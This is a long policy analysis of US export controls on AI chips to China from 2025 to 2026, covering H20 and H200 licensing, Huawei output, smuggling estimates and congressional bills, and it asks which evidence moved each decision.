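In December 2025, the Institute for Progress, which had opposed H20 sales in April, estimated how much AI computing power the United States and China would each get from chips produced in 2026. With no American exports to China and no smuggling, it expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on how many chips China bought and how much developers used 4-bit arithmetic.

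The low end of that range assumes very large, unrestricted Chinese purchases. The January 2026 rule restricted those purchases, and Beijing has restricted them much more, so the estimate is best read as an upper bound on the policy's effect.

According to export records, BIS had approved about 880,000 chips for China by May 2026. If all of them were H200s, their combined processing speed would equal that of the same number of H100s. The H20 restriction of April 2025 had kept out roughly as many chips, but their combined processing speed equaled that of only 130,000 H100s.

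The effect of the approved chips would depend on how many of its own chips Huawei can produce. This table uses the 910C's advertised speed and excludes other Chinese chips.

| Ascend 910Cs made in a year | H100-equivalents | Added by 880,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 158,000 | 560 percent |
| 1 million | 789,000 | 110 percent |
| 3 million | 2.4 million | 37 percent |

At the 60 percent of an H100 that Lewis gives Huawei's best chip, the additions would be about a third larger.

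#### The case for selling

The strongest argument for selling H200s assumes the bottom row of the table, where Huawei can make 3 million chips a year. In that case, refusing to sell them would slow Chinese laboratories slightly but give Huawei every customer in the country. Selling a chip one generation behind Blackwell would keep some of those customers for Nvidia, with the revenue as an added benefit, and American laboratories would still get the newest hardware first.

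If the figures in the top row are right, the same sales would multiply China's supply several times over, and Huawei would lose little business because it couldn't have filled the orders. The two sides also disagree about values, such as how much an 18-month lead is worth, but much of the dispute depends on one number that the administration has not published.

Opponents also object to the chips' likely users. At a House hearing on January 14, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, said private Chinese companies were buying American chips to make China's military more dominant. He compared the sales to missile exports, which Congress reviews. Matt Pottinger, the former Trump adviser, urged Congress to reverse the policy.

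### Licenses without deliveries

China was slow to take the offer. By the time BIS published its rule, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had defended H20 sales, was saying China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Chinese customs had reportedly stopped clearing the chips, and officials had told companies to buy them only if necessary.

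BIS approved licenses anyway, and on November 19, 2026, Mast used a power in the export control law to release the records, which the department normally keeps confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), citing a BIS summary dated May 11, reports that BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent, across 21 applications.

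The 50 percent limit may explain part of the gap. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H200. Even if all of them had been H200s sold to American customers, Nvidia could have sent China at most 2 million under the limit. Several applications may also have covered the same expected sales.

Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the numbers for four of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. The Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), so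 the overlap may reflect less badly on BIS than it appears to. The committee also accused Nvidia of asking to use possible smuggling fronts as go-betweens for some of the sales.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped." In mid-July, a US trade official told Congress that only a very small quantity had shipped.

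#### Beijing's limits

China's main economic planning agency had to approve each purchase. In July, The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, with total approvals possibly below 200,000. Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for running finished models. This split was reasonable because the H200's advantage over Chinese chips is larger in training, where CUDA also matters more.

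The first sizable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A cluster of 10,000 H200s could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about 12 days. At 40 percent of its advertised speed, it would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which the Diffusion Framework had controlled model weights.

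Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run them. By early November, about 600,000 H200s were there pending permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Based on Nvidia's figures for similar servers, those chips would need about 765 megawatts, not counting cooling. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sending the chips there would already have required licenses.

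Chinese demand for American hardware was evidently strong despite Beijing's preferences. Companies also bought chips through unofficial channels and turned to less powerful ones. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

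#### Nvidia stops shipping

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. At $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 chips, which suggests that Nvidia had not yet booked most of the Hong Kong stock as sales. The 25 percent tariff on that amount would be about $600 million.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, announced the figure on November 17. She also said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits would have been a sufficient reason, since hundreds of thousands of chips were already waiting. Nvidia was also under investigation in Washington, and BIS had issued its rule on remote access the day before.

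Huang returned as chief executive by the end of the month after Trump vouched for him, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

The H200 decision gave Congress a reason to write chip controls into law so that a president could not change them alone. Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. The original bill would have given Congress 30 days' notice before BIS could license exports of advanced AI chips to China and six other countries.

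By July 2026, supporters were trying to attach the bill and two others to the annual defense act, and Beijing called the move a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so a bill attached to one is much more likely to become law than it would be alone. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) describes the three bills as they stood on December 4.

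- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The bill also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad.
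- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened the servicing ban, so companies could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

Under the first bill, BIS could still license H200 sales case by case unless Congress objected. The bill would also write Trump's own ban on Blackwell sales into law. The main change would be that he could no longer alter that ban during the next trade negotiation. The MATCH Act might affect China more over time, because it deals with Huawei's ability to make its own chips.

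House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills. On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the bills needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that he had not signaled his support before.

He did so shortly before a hearing at which senators questioned Huang about Nvidia's compliance with export controls. Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican leading the Senate effort for the AI Overwatch Act, reminded him that Nvidia had lobbied against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, with White House support. Banks asked why he now favored tighter rules. Nvidia had announced that week that it would require some foreign cloud companies to install software that can track its processors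 for government audits.

Neither chamber had voted on the final defense act by December 4, and its text was still to come.

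## Which indicators, if any, moved each decision

No single indicator in the public record explains every decision. New evidence about DeepSeek probably contributed to the H20 restriction in April 2025, and an assessment of Huawei may have helped officials settle on the H200 that December. Trade bargaining, lobbying and the change of administration explain the other decisions better. This judgment depends on how the indicators changed and how much of that change officials could have known about when they acted.

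### Four indicators, 2024 to 2026

The table gives central estimates. Several of them appeared only after the decisions they bear on.

| Indicator | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend chips Huawei made | 200,000 (910B only) | 800,000 | 1.5 million (forecast) |
| Lag of Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months (average since 2023) | About 4 months in July, almost 8 in December | About 8 months in April |
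| H100-equivalents smuggled into China | 159,000 | 480,000 | No estimate |
| Cyber ability of the best models | No comparable series | No comparable series | A leading Chinese model well behind the frontier in July |

#### Chinese chips

Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In June 2025, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that he expected Huawei to make 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He also warned against "a false sense of security" because China was "catching up quickly", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

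Kessler's figure now looks much too low. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Some of the difference may come from what Kessler was counting. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as referring to "production capacity", whereas Huawei built many of its 2025 chips from TSMC silicon and Korean memory that it had stockpiled or smuggled.

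Estimates also differ because some analysts count dies, the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip. JP Morgan expected Chinese factories to supply Huawei with 600,000 to 650,000 large dies in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* (2025). Each 910C contains two, so that would be enough for only about 300,000 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* took the most optimistic view of Chinese capacity, calculating that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they made nothing else. But Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch expects Chinese suppliers to make enough of it in 2026 for only about 240,000 of Huawei's best new chips.

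Huawei's chips have not improved as their number has grown. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has a TPP of about 8,000, roughly half that of an H100 and below the 12,500 of its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get more usable ones from each wafer. Epoch forecasts 1.5 million Ascends for 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output.

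Chinese output rose quickly but stayed very small compared with Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tested an assumption it presented as very aggressive, 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 and 2 million in 2026, and still found that Huawei would have only 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025 and 4 percent in 2026. Epoch's later estimate for 2025 matches that assumption, and its estimate of Huawei's share in 2026 is still under 4 percent. Officials can cite the number of chips as evidence that China is catching up or the share as evidence that it is falling behind.

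#### The gap between models

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. By that measure, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The scores suggest that the gap widened in the second half of 2025. In July, a Qwen model from Alibaba scored 145.3, just above a Google model from March and below OpenAI's o3 from April, which scored 146.8. The main Chinese releases that autumn, from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, also scored about 145. When Trump announced the H200 decision in December, they still had not passed o3, which was almost eight months old, and Google's newest model had reached 154. The margins of error are several points wide, so the size of the change is uncertain.

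The Commerce Department runs its own evaluations of AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), however, concludes that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". These findings can both be true because scores bunch together at the top when all the models get most of a test right, even if one country's models reached that level eight months later.

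Officials gave no figure for this gap when they explained any of the six decisions.

#### Smuggling

Gregory Allen told the House science committee that by mid-2024 journalists had interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. In June 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024 (CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025)). In 2025, officials therefore had good evidence of large-scale smuggling but no reliable count of the smuggled chips.

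Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the fullest series of smuggling estimates. Epoch combined two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and news reports, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second uses the number of black-market dealers in China and the volume each handles. The combined estimate is 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, but the 2025 figure could be anywhere from 189,000 to 1.3 million. The estimates depend heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch puts at about a quarter but thinks could be as low as a tenth.

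Even the low end for 2025 is close to the 220,000 H100-equivalents that China had received in legal H20s before the April restriction. Customs data provide some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

#### Military and cyber power

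The danger posed by the best AI models is the indicator closest to the purpose of the controls, and it has the worst data. BIS cited AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks in January 2025, but no public series tracks how that danger changed from one decision to the next.

The clearest public evidence dates from 2026, too late to influence any decision made in 2025, though it could have influenced the remote-access rule of November 2026. David Feith (2026), a former senior technology official on the National Security Council, described Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. The British and American testing institutes then examined Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and found it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tests (UK AISI and CAISI's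 *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

### What the rival explanations predict

**Trade bargaining** predicts that Washington will change its controls on China around negotiations, tightening them to gain leverage or retaliate and loosening them to win concessions or protect a truce. The H20 came back on sale after the London talks, and the H200 decision followed the meeting in Busan. The clearest example is a related control, the rule extending the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Feith testified that the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation, although he thought the rule made sense. Trade bargaining explains little about the limits for India or Poland.

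If **lobbying** explained these decisions, policy should have loosened soon after executives got access to the president, and in ways their companies wanted. But the government tightened the H20 controls days after Jensen Huang's dinner at Mar-a-Lago, which fits this explanation only if the lobbying failed. Lobbying also doesn't explain why Nvidia got permission to sell the H200 in December when it had been preparing a Blackwell chip for China.

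If **revenue** had driven the decisions, the government would be expected to attach payments to its approvals and then push for sales to begin. The July 2025 decision fits this poorly, because officials promised the H20 licenses almost a month before Trump described the 15 percent payment. The December announcement did include the 25 percent charge. If the roughly 880,000 chips approved by May 2026 had all been H200s taxed at $6,750 each, the Treasury would have received $5.9 billion, about a tenth of one percent of what the federal government collects in a year. By late February it had received nothing, because Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). Revenue better explains the requirement that H200s pass through the United States than the decision to let China buy them.

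If the **change of administration** explained these decisions, we would expect a burst of reversals of Biden's policies early in 2025, then a fairly steady course. The end of the Diffusion Framework fits this pattern well. The H20 restriction fits poorly because many Biden officials had wanted it too. The decision to lift it three months later doesn't fit either, since the same people were in office.

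These explanations overlap. Earlier presidents had kept export controls out of trade talks, according to the former negotiator Wendy Cutler, so the change of administration made it possible to bargain with them. Lobbying is also more likely to succeed when a president is willing to trade controls away. In May 2026, lobbying and trade bargaining were hard to tell apart. Trump added Huang to his trip to Beijing at the last minute, and Huang brought two requests for the Chinese government, that it admit the H200s and that it ease its controls on rare-earth magnets and gallium, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*.

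### The four questions put to each decision

| Decision | Did officials name a measurable fact? | Had it changed? | Did it point the way policy moved? | Did they write down what would reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework, January 2025 | **Partly.** BIS cited intelligence assessments of AI-assisted weapons but published no measurement behind its chip limits. | **Probably.** Models had improved since October 2023, and more countries were planning large data centers. | **Yes.** Both changes favored wider controls, though not any particular limit. | **Partly.** The threshold for model weights rose automatically, but the chip limits did not. |
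| H20 stopped, April 2025 | **No.** The government named a risk of supercomputer use without saying that anyone had done it. | **Probably.** Chinese orders had jumped after DeepSeek's releases, though the government did not cite them. | **Yes.** More than a million chips on order made very large clusters more likely. | **No.** The requirement was to last indefinitely. |
| Framework dropped, May 2025 | **No.** BIS predicted burdens on companies but did not estimate them. | **Partly.** Foreign governments had protested since January, but no company had yet had to comply. | **Yes.** The protests were a reason to loosen the rule. | **No.** BIS promised a replacement without a date or terms. |
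| H20 released, July 2025 | **Yes.** Bessent said Huawei and others already had an equivalent chip. | **Not visibly.** Officials cited no new test, and Kessler had called Huawei's output very limited a month earlier. | **Unclear.** An equal chip made selling safer, but a shortage of them meant that sales would add a lot. | **No.** Officials published no condition for stopping sales again. |
| Export program, July 2025 | **No.** Trump's order aimed to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI but gave no figure for it. | **Unknown.** Without a baseline, nobody can say whether dependence had grown. | **Unclear.** Growing dependence would have supported the program, if officials had shown it. | **No.** The order set no target and no end date. |
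| H200 allowed, December 2025 | **Only anonymously.** An unnamed source described an assessment of Huawei that BIS left out of its rule. | **Probably.** Huawei made far more chips in 2025 than Kessler had forecast. | **Partly.** More Huawei chips would make a ban less effective, but they could also be a reason to keep it. | **No.** BIS set no schedule for raising the limits and no condition for lowering them. |

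No decision gets a clear yes on all four. The January framework comes closest, mainly because BIS made one threshold depend on the performance of published models. BIS published the rule a week before Biden left office, and that deadline explains the date better than any indicator does. Officials still seem to have adopted the framework for the security reasons they gave.

The change of administration best explains the May 2025 decision. New officials disliked a rule they had inherited, Nvidia and Oracle had been attacking it for months, and the compliance deadline was two days away. The explanation for the export program is similar. The administration believed in spreading American technology, the industry stood to gain, and officials didn't need new evidence to start promoting exports.

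### The same chip stopped and released within three months

The H20 gives the cleanest test because the chip, the president, the agency and the law all stayed the same between April and July 2025. Whatever caused the reversal must have changed or become more important during those three months.

Chinese chip output is unlikely to have moved the decision to release the H20. Huawei's new Ascend 920 was not yet in mass production, and Kessler testified in June that Huawei could make only 200,000 chips. That would have left most of China's demand unmet, which makes it hard to argue that the government released the H20 because Huawei had caught up.

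Smuggling is a more plausible influence on the decision than officials' statements suggest. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China during the three months of the restriction. Epoch converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, many of them Blackwells. The restriction kept out H20s with the combined processing speed of about 130,000 H100s, so smuggled chips could have replaced at most a third of that, and some would have come in anyway. An official could have argued that chips were reaching China despite the ban and that legal sales at least brought in money for an American company. None of the senior officials who defended the decision in July seems to have made this argument.

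China's leverage grew because its rare-earth controls showed Washington how quickly American factories could run short of magnets. Huang's access to Trump matters too, since Nvidia announced the reversal shortly after the two men met.

Neither bargaining nor lobbying is quite enough to explain the decision alone. The London deal did not include the H20, and both governments were already carrying it out, so bargaining does not explain why the announcement came on July 14. Lobbying does explain the timing, but Huang had also lobbied in April and failed. Most plausibly, the magnet shortage made Trump willing to soften a control that annoyed Beijing, and Huang's visit determined the timing and the choice of chip. Bessent's "mosaic" remark and the Chinese denial of any exchange are both compatible with this account.

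### Chips sold and chips rented

In January 2026 BIS made it easier for Chinese companies to buy H200s, and in November it made it harder for them to rent American chips in other countries. A government worried mainly about China's total computing power would probably restrict sales and ease rentals, because Washington can cut off access to rented chips but cannot recover chips once they are sold.

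A foreign data center needs a license once it provides about 760 H100-equivalents to Chinese customers. BIS had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, which would be almost 200 times that rental threshold if they were H200s. Even the 4,000 approved for the carmaker BYD would be about five times the threshold. BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, so the policies don't strictly contradict each other, but they reflect very different ideas of how much computing power deserves attention.

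The November rule's threshold counts H100s and H200s as well as Blackwells, and the rule has no exception for chips that BIS would license for sale. It therefore does not fit a security argument that could otherwise connect these decisions. Data centers in Malaysia or Singapore can offer Blackwells, which Trump has refused to sell to China, so officials might want to let Chinese companies get H200s by any route but block every route to Blackwells.

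Officials had new evidence by November. In March, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House in July that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle, and asked to increase their positions from 299 to 669. The cyber evidence was also new. All of this supported tighter rules, so the November decision does reasonably well on whether the facts had changed and whether the new facts supported it.

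The same facts also bear on direct sales. An H200 in Shenzhen can train a hacking model just as well as an H200 in Johor, and American inspectors have a much better chance of visiting Johor. BIS did not withdraw the H200 policy or publish a reason for treating direct sales and cloud access differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* treats them as parts of one problem. It calls cloud access a path of least resistance for restricted companies and also predicts that H200 sales will help China develop better frontier models.

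The need for a rental rule was not new either. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS issued its H200 rule the next day but did not regulate rentals for another ten months. The Megaspeed affair explains the November rental rule better than any indicator does. Revenue may explain part of the difference in treatment, because the US government collects 25 percent on an H200 that goes to China through the United States and nothing on a chip rented in Malaysia. Trade bargaining is a poor explanation, since the administration issued a rule Beijing was bound to dislike on the day Trump left for Asia.

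This is a weaker test than the H20 case. The two rules came ten months apart, and the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the second one, so the difference may partly reflect which officials had more influence.

### Eighteen countries' worth of chips

The Diffusion Framework and the H200 policy used the same unit, which makes it possible to compare how much computing power each administration was prepared to let go. Records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in November 2026 cover 879,868 chips approved for China by May. If all of them were H200s, the slower of the two chips that BIS had named:

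879,868 × 15,824 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

The framework allotted each middle-group country 790 million TPP in ordinary licenses for 2025 through 2027:

13.9 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 17.6

So in about six months, BIS approved at least 17 times as much computing power for China as the framework would have allowed India, which has a similar population, to import under ordinary licenses in three years. Any AMD MI325Xs among the approved chips would raise the figure, because each has about a third more TPP. Tencent's 150,000 chips alone are three times a country's allotment.

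The comparison exaggerates the difference in some ways. A middle-group country could double its allotment by signing an agreement with Washington, which lowers the ratio to about nine. It could also get chips through vetted companies, each with its own limit of up to 5.06 billion TPP per country by 2027, and China's approvals are less than three times that limit. The comparison also counts approvals rather than deliveries, and Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter ending in October come to only about 1.8 times a country's allotment.

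Even after these adjustments, the two policies cannot rest on the same view of the danger. In January, the framework gave China no allotment and treated 50,000 H100s in Brazil as worth limiting. By December, the government considered hundreds of thousands of H200s in China acceptable. An indicator could justify both decisions only if something had happened during 2025 to account for that change. Huawei's progress might justify some increase for China, but it has no bearing on Brazil. A change in officials' goals explains the difference much more easily.

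### The best case that evidence mattered

The April 2025 restriction is the strongest example of an indicator moving a decision. DeepSeek's R1 had made the H20's main strength, memory bandwidth, more important, and within three months of R1's release the government had restricted any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. An engineer who had studied reasoning models would have picked the same features, so someone in the government had evidently understood the technical argument.

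But the government never said that DeepSeek was the reason, and some officials had wanted the restriction before R1 existed. The White House also reportedly shelved a version of it after the Mar-a-Lago dinner, but the letter arrived days later, which doesn't look like a steady response to evidence. The July reversal fits the DeepSeek explanation even less well. Reasoning models needed at least as much memory bandwidth in July as in April, so if that was why the government restricted the H20, the reason still applied. DeepSeek may well have helped cause the April decision without being important enough to prevent its reversal.

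Huawei's chip output may have moved the December decision. By autumn, officials could have learned that Huawei was on course to make several times as many chips as Kessler had forecast to Congress. A sensible official would then have concluded that withholding American chips hurt China less than expected, and might have looked for a chip that, like the H200, could compete with Huawei's but was well behind Nvidia's best. According to Bloomberg's source, officials considered both more and less permissive options, and Trump refused to sell Blackwells. If revenue or lobbying had been the only consideration, the more expensive Blackwell would have been the obvious choice.

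Epoch's forecast casts doubt on this account. Officials reportedly expected Huawei to make a few million 910Cs in 2026, but Epoch forecasts 1.5 million Ascends of all kinds, including only 430,000 910Cs. Those 910Cs depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during 2026. The government therefore seems to have underestimated Huawei's output when it was restricting the H20 and overestimated it when it was releasing the H200. Honest mistakes could explain this pattern, since output is difficult to estimate, but so could officials looking for numbers to support a decision they had already made.

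Trump's public argument was also different. According to Reuters, he said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, an argument that could hold even if Huawei had not caught up. Three people told The Information that after Trump's decision, Kessler pushed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). That is hard to reconcile with a policy of judging each application on its facts, although new licensing systems are often slow and a manager can have good reasons to speed them up.

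### What classified assessments could hide

The government may have had better evidence than it published. Intelligence agencies could have known how many usable chips Chinese factories were getting from each wafer, how much foreign memory Huawei had left, or which chips the Chinese military was using. Publishing such facts might have revealed how the agencies got them. Officials could also have known of a private understanding with Beijing that neither side wanted to admit.

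Licensing is confidential too. When Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks reviewed the first H200 license in March 2026, they said it showed the risks of the policy but could not give details (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026)). In a January letter released by the Office of Rep. Amo, House members had asked the Commerce Department what analysis it did before deciding that the sales would benefit the United States. The licensing records made public in November contain company names and quantities, which don't show what analysis the department did.

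Secret evidence could justify the December decision. A better count of Huawei's production might have supported the estimate of a few million chips, even if the forecast later proved wrong. Such evidence is much less likely to justify the two H20 decisions, because the agencies would have had to find strong grounds for a ban by April and equally strong grounds against it by July, while Kessler was telling Congress in June that Huawei's output was very limited. His testimony also shows that officials can publish an assessment's conclusion without its sources. They did so when the conclusion supported the controls, but in December they left an anonymous source to make a similar claim.

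### How rising Huawei output supported both sides

Even a perfect count of Huawei's chips would not have settled the argument, because each side had a use for any answer.

| | If Huawei makes few chips | If Huawei makes many chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Chinese developers still need American chips, so sales can keep them dependent. | A ban would only give Huawei the market. |
| Withhold | Each American chip adds a lot to China's supply. | China is catching up, and American chips would speed it up. |

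Lutnick and Bessent both defended the H20 sales, but Lutnick's talk of "addicted" developers belongs in the first column and Bessent's claim that Huawei had an equivalent chip belongs in the second. Supporters of controls also differed. Feith pointed to Huawei's weakness, citing an estimate that it would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026, while Kessler had cited China's rapid progress a year earlier to warn against complacency. All four could be sincere, but they could also all keep their conclusions if Huawei's output doubled.

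The number's policy implications depend on whether H200s replace Huawei's Ascend chips or add to everything Huawei can make. The evidence for 2026 suggests that they add to it. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Chinese factories can barely keep up with demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The H200s approved by May would add about 880,000 H100-equivalents, equal to Epoch's forecast for Huawei's entire output that year. If they all arrived, they would roughly double the new computing power available from Huawei alone, and Huawei would lose few orders.

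The argument for selling gets stronger if Huawei's memory shortage eases. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. At some point after that, losing orders to Nvidia might slow Huawei down. An administration that wanted to follow this indicator could have published the levels of Huawei output at which it would start and stop allowing sales of a given chip, but neither administration did.
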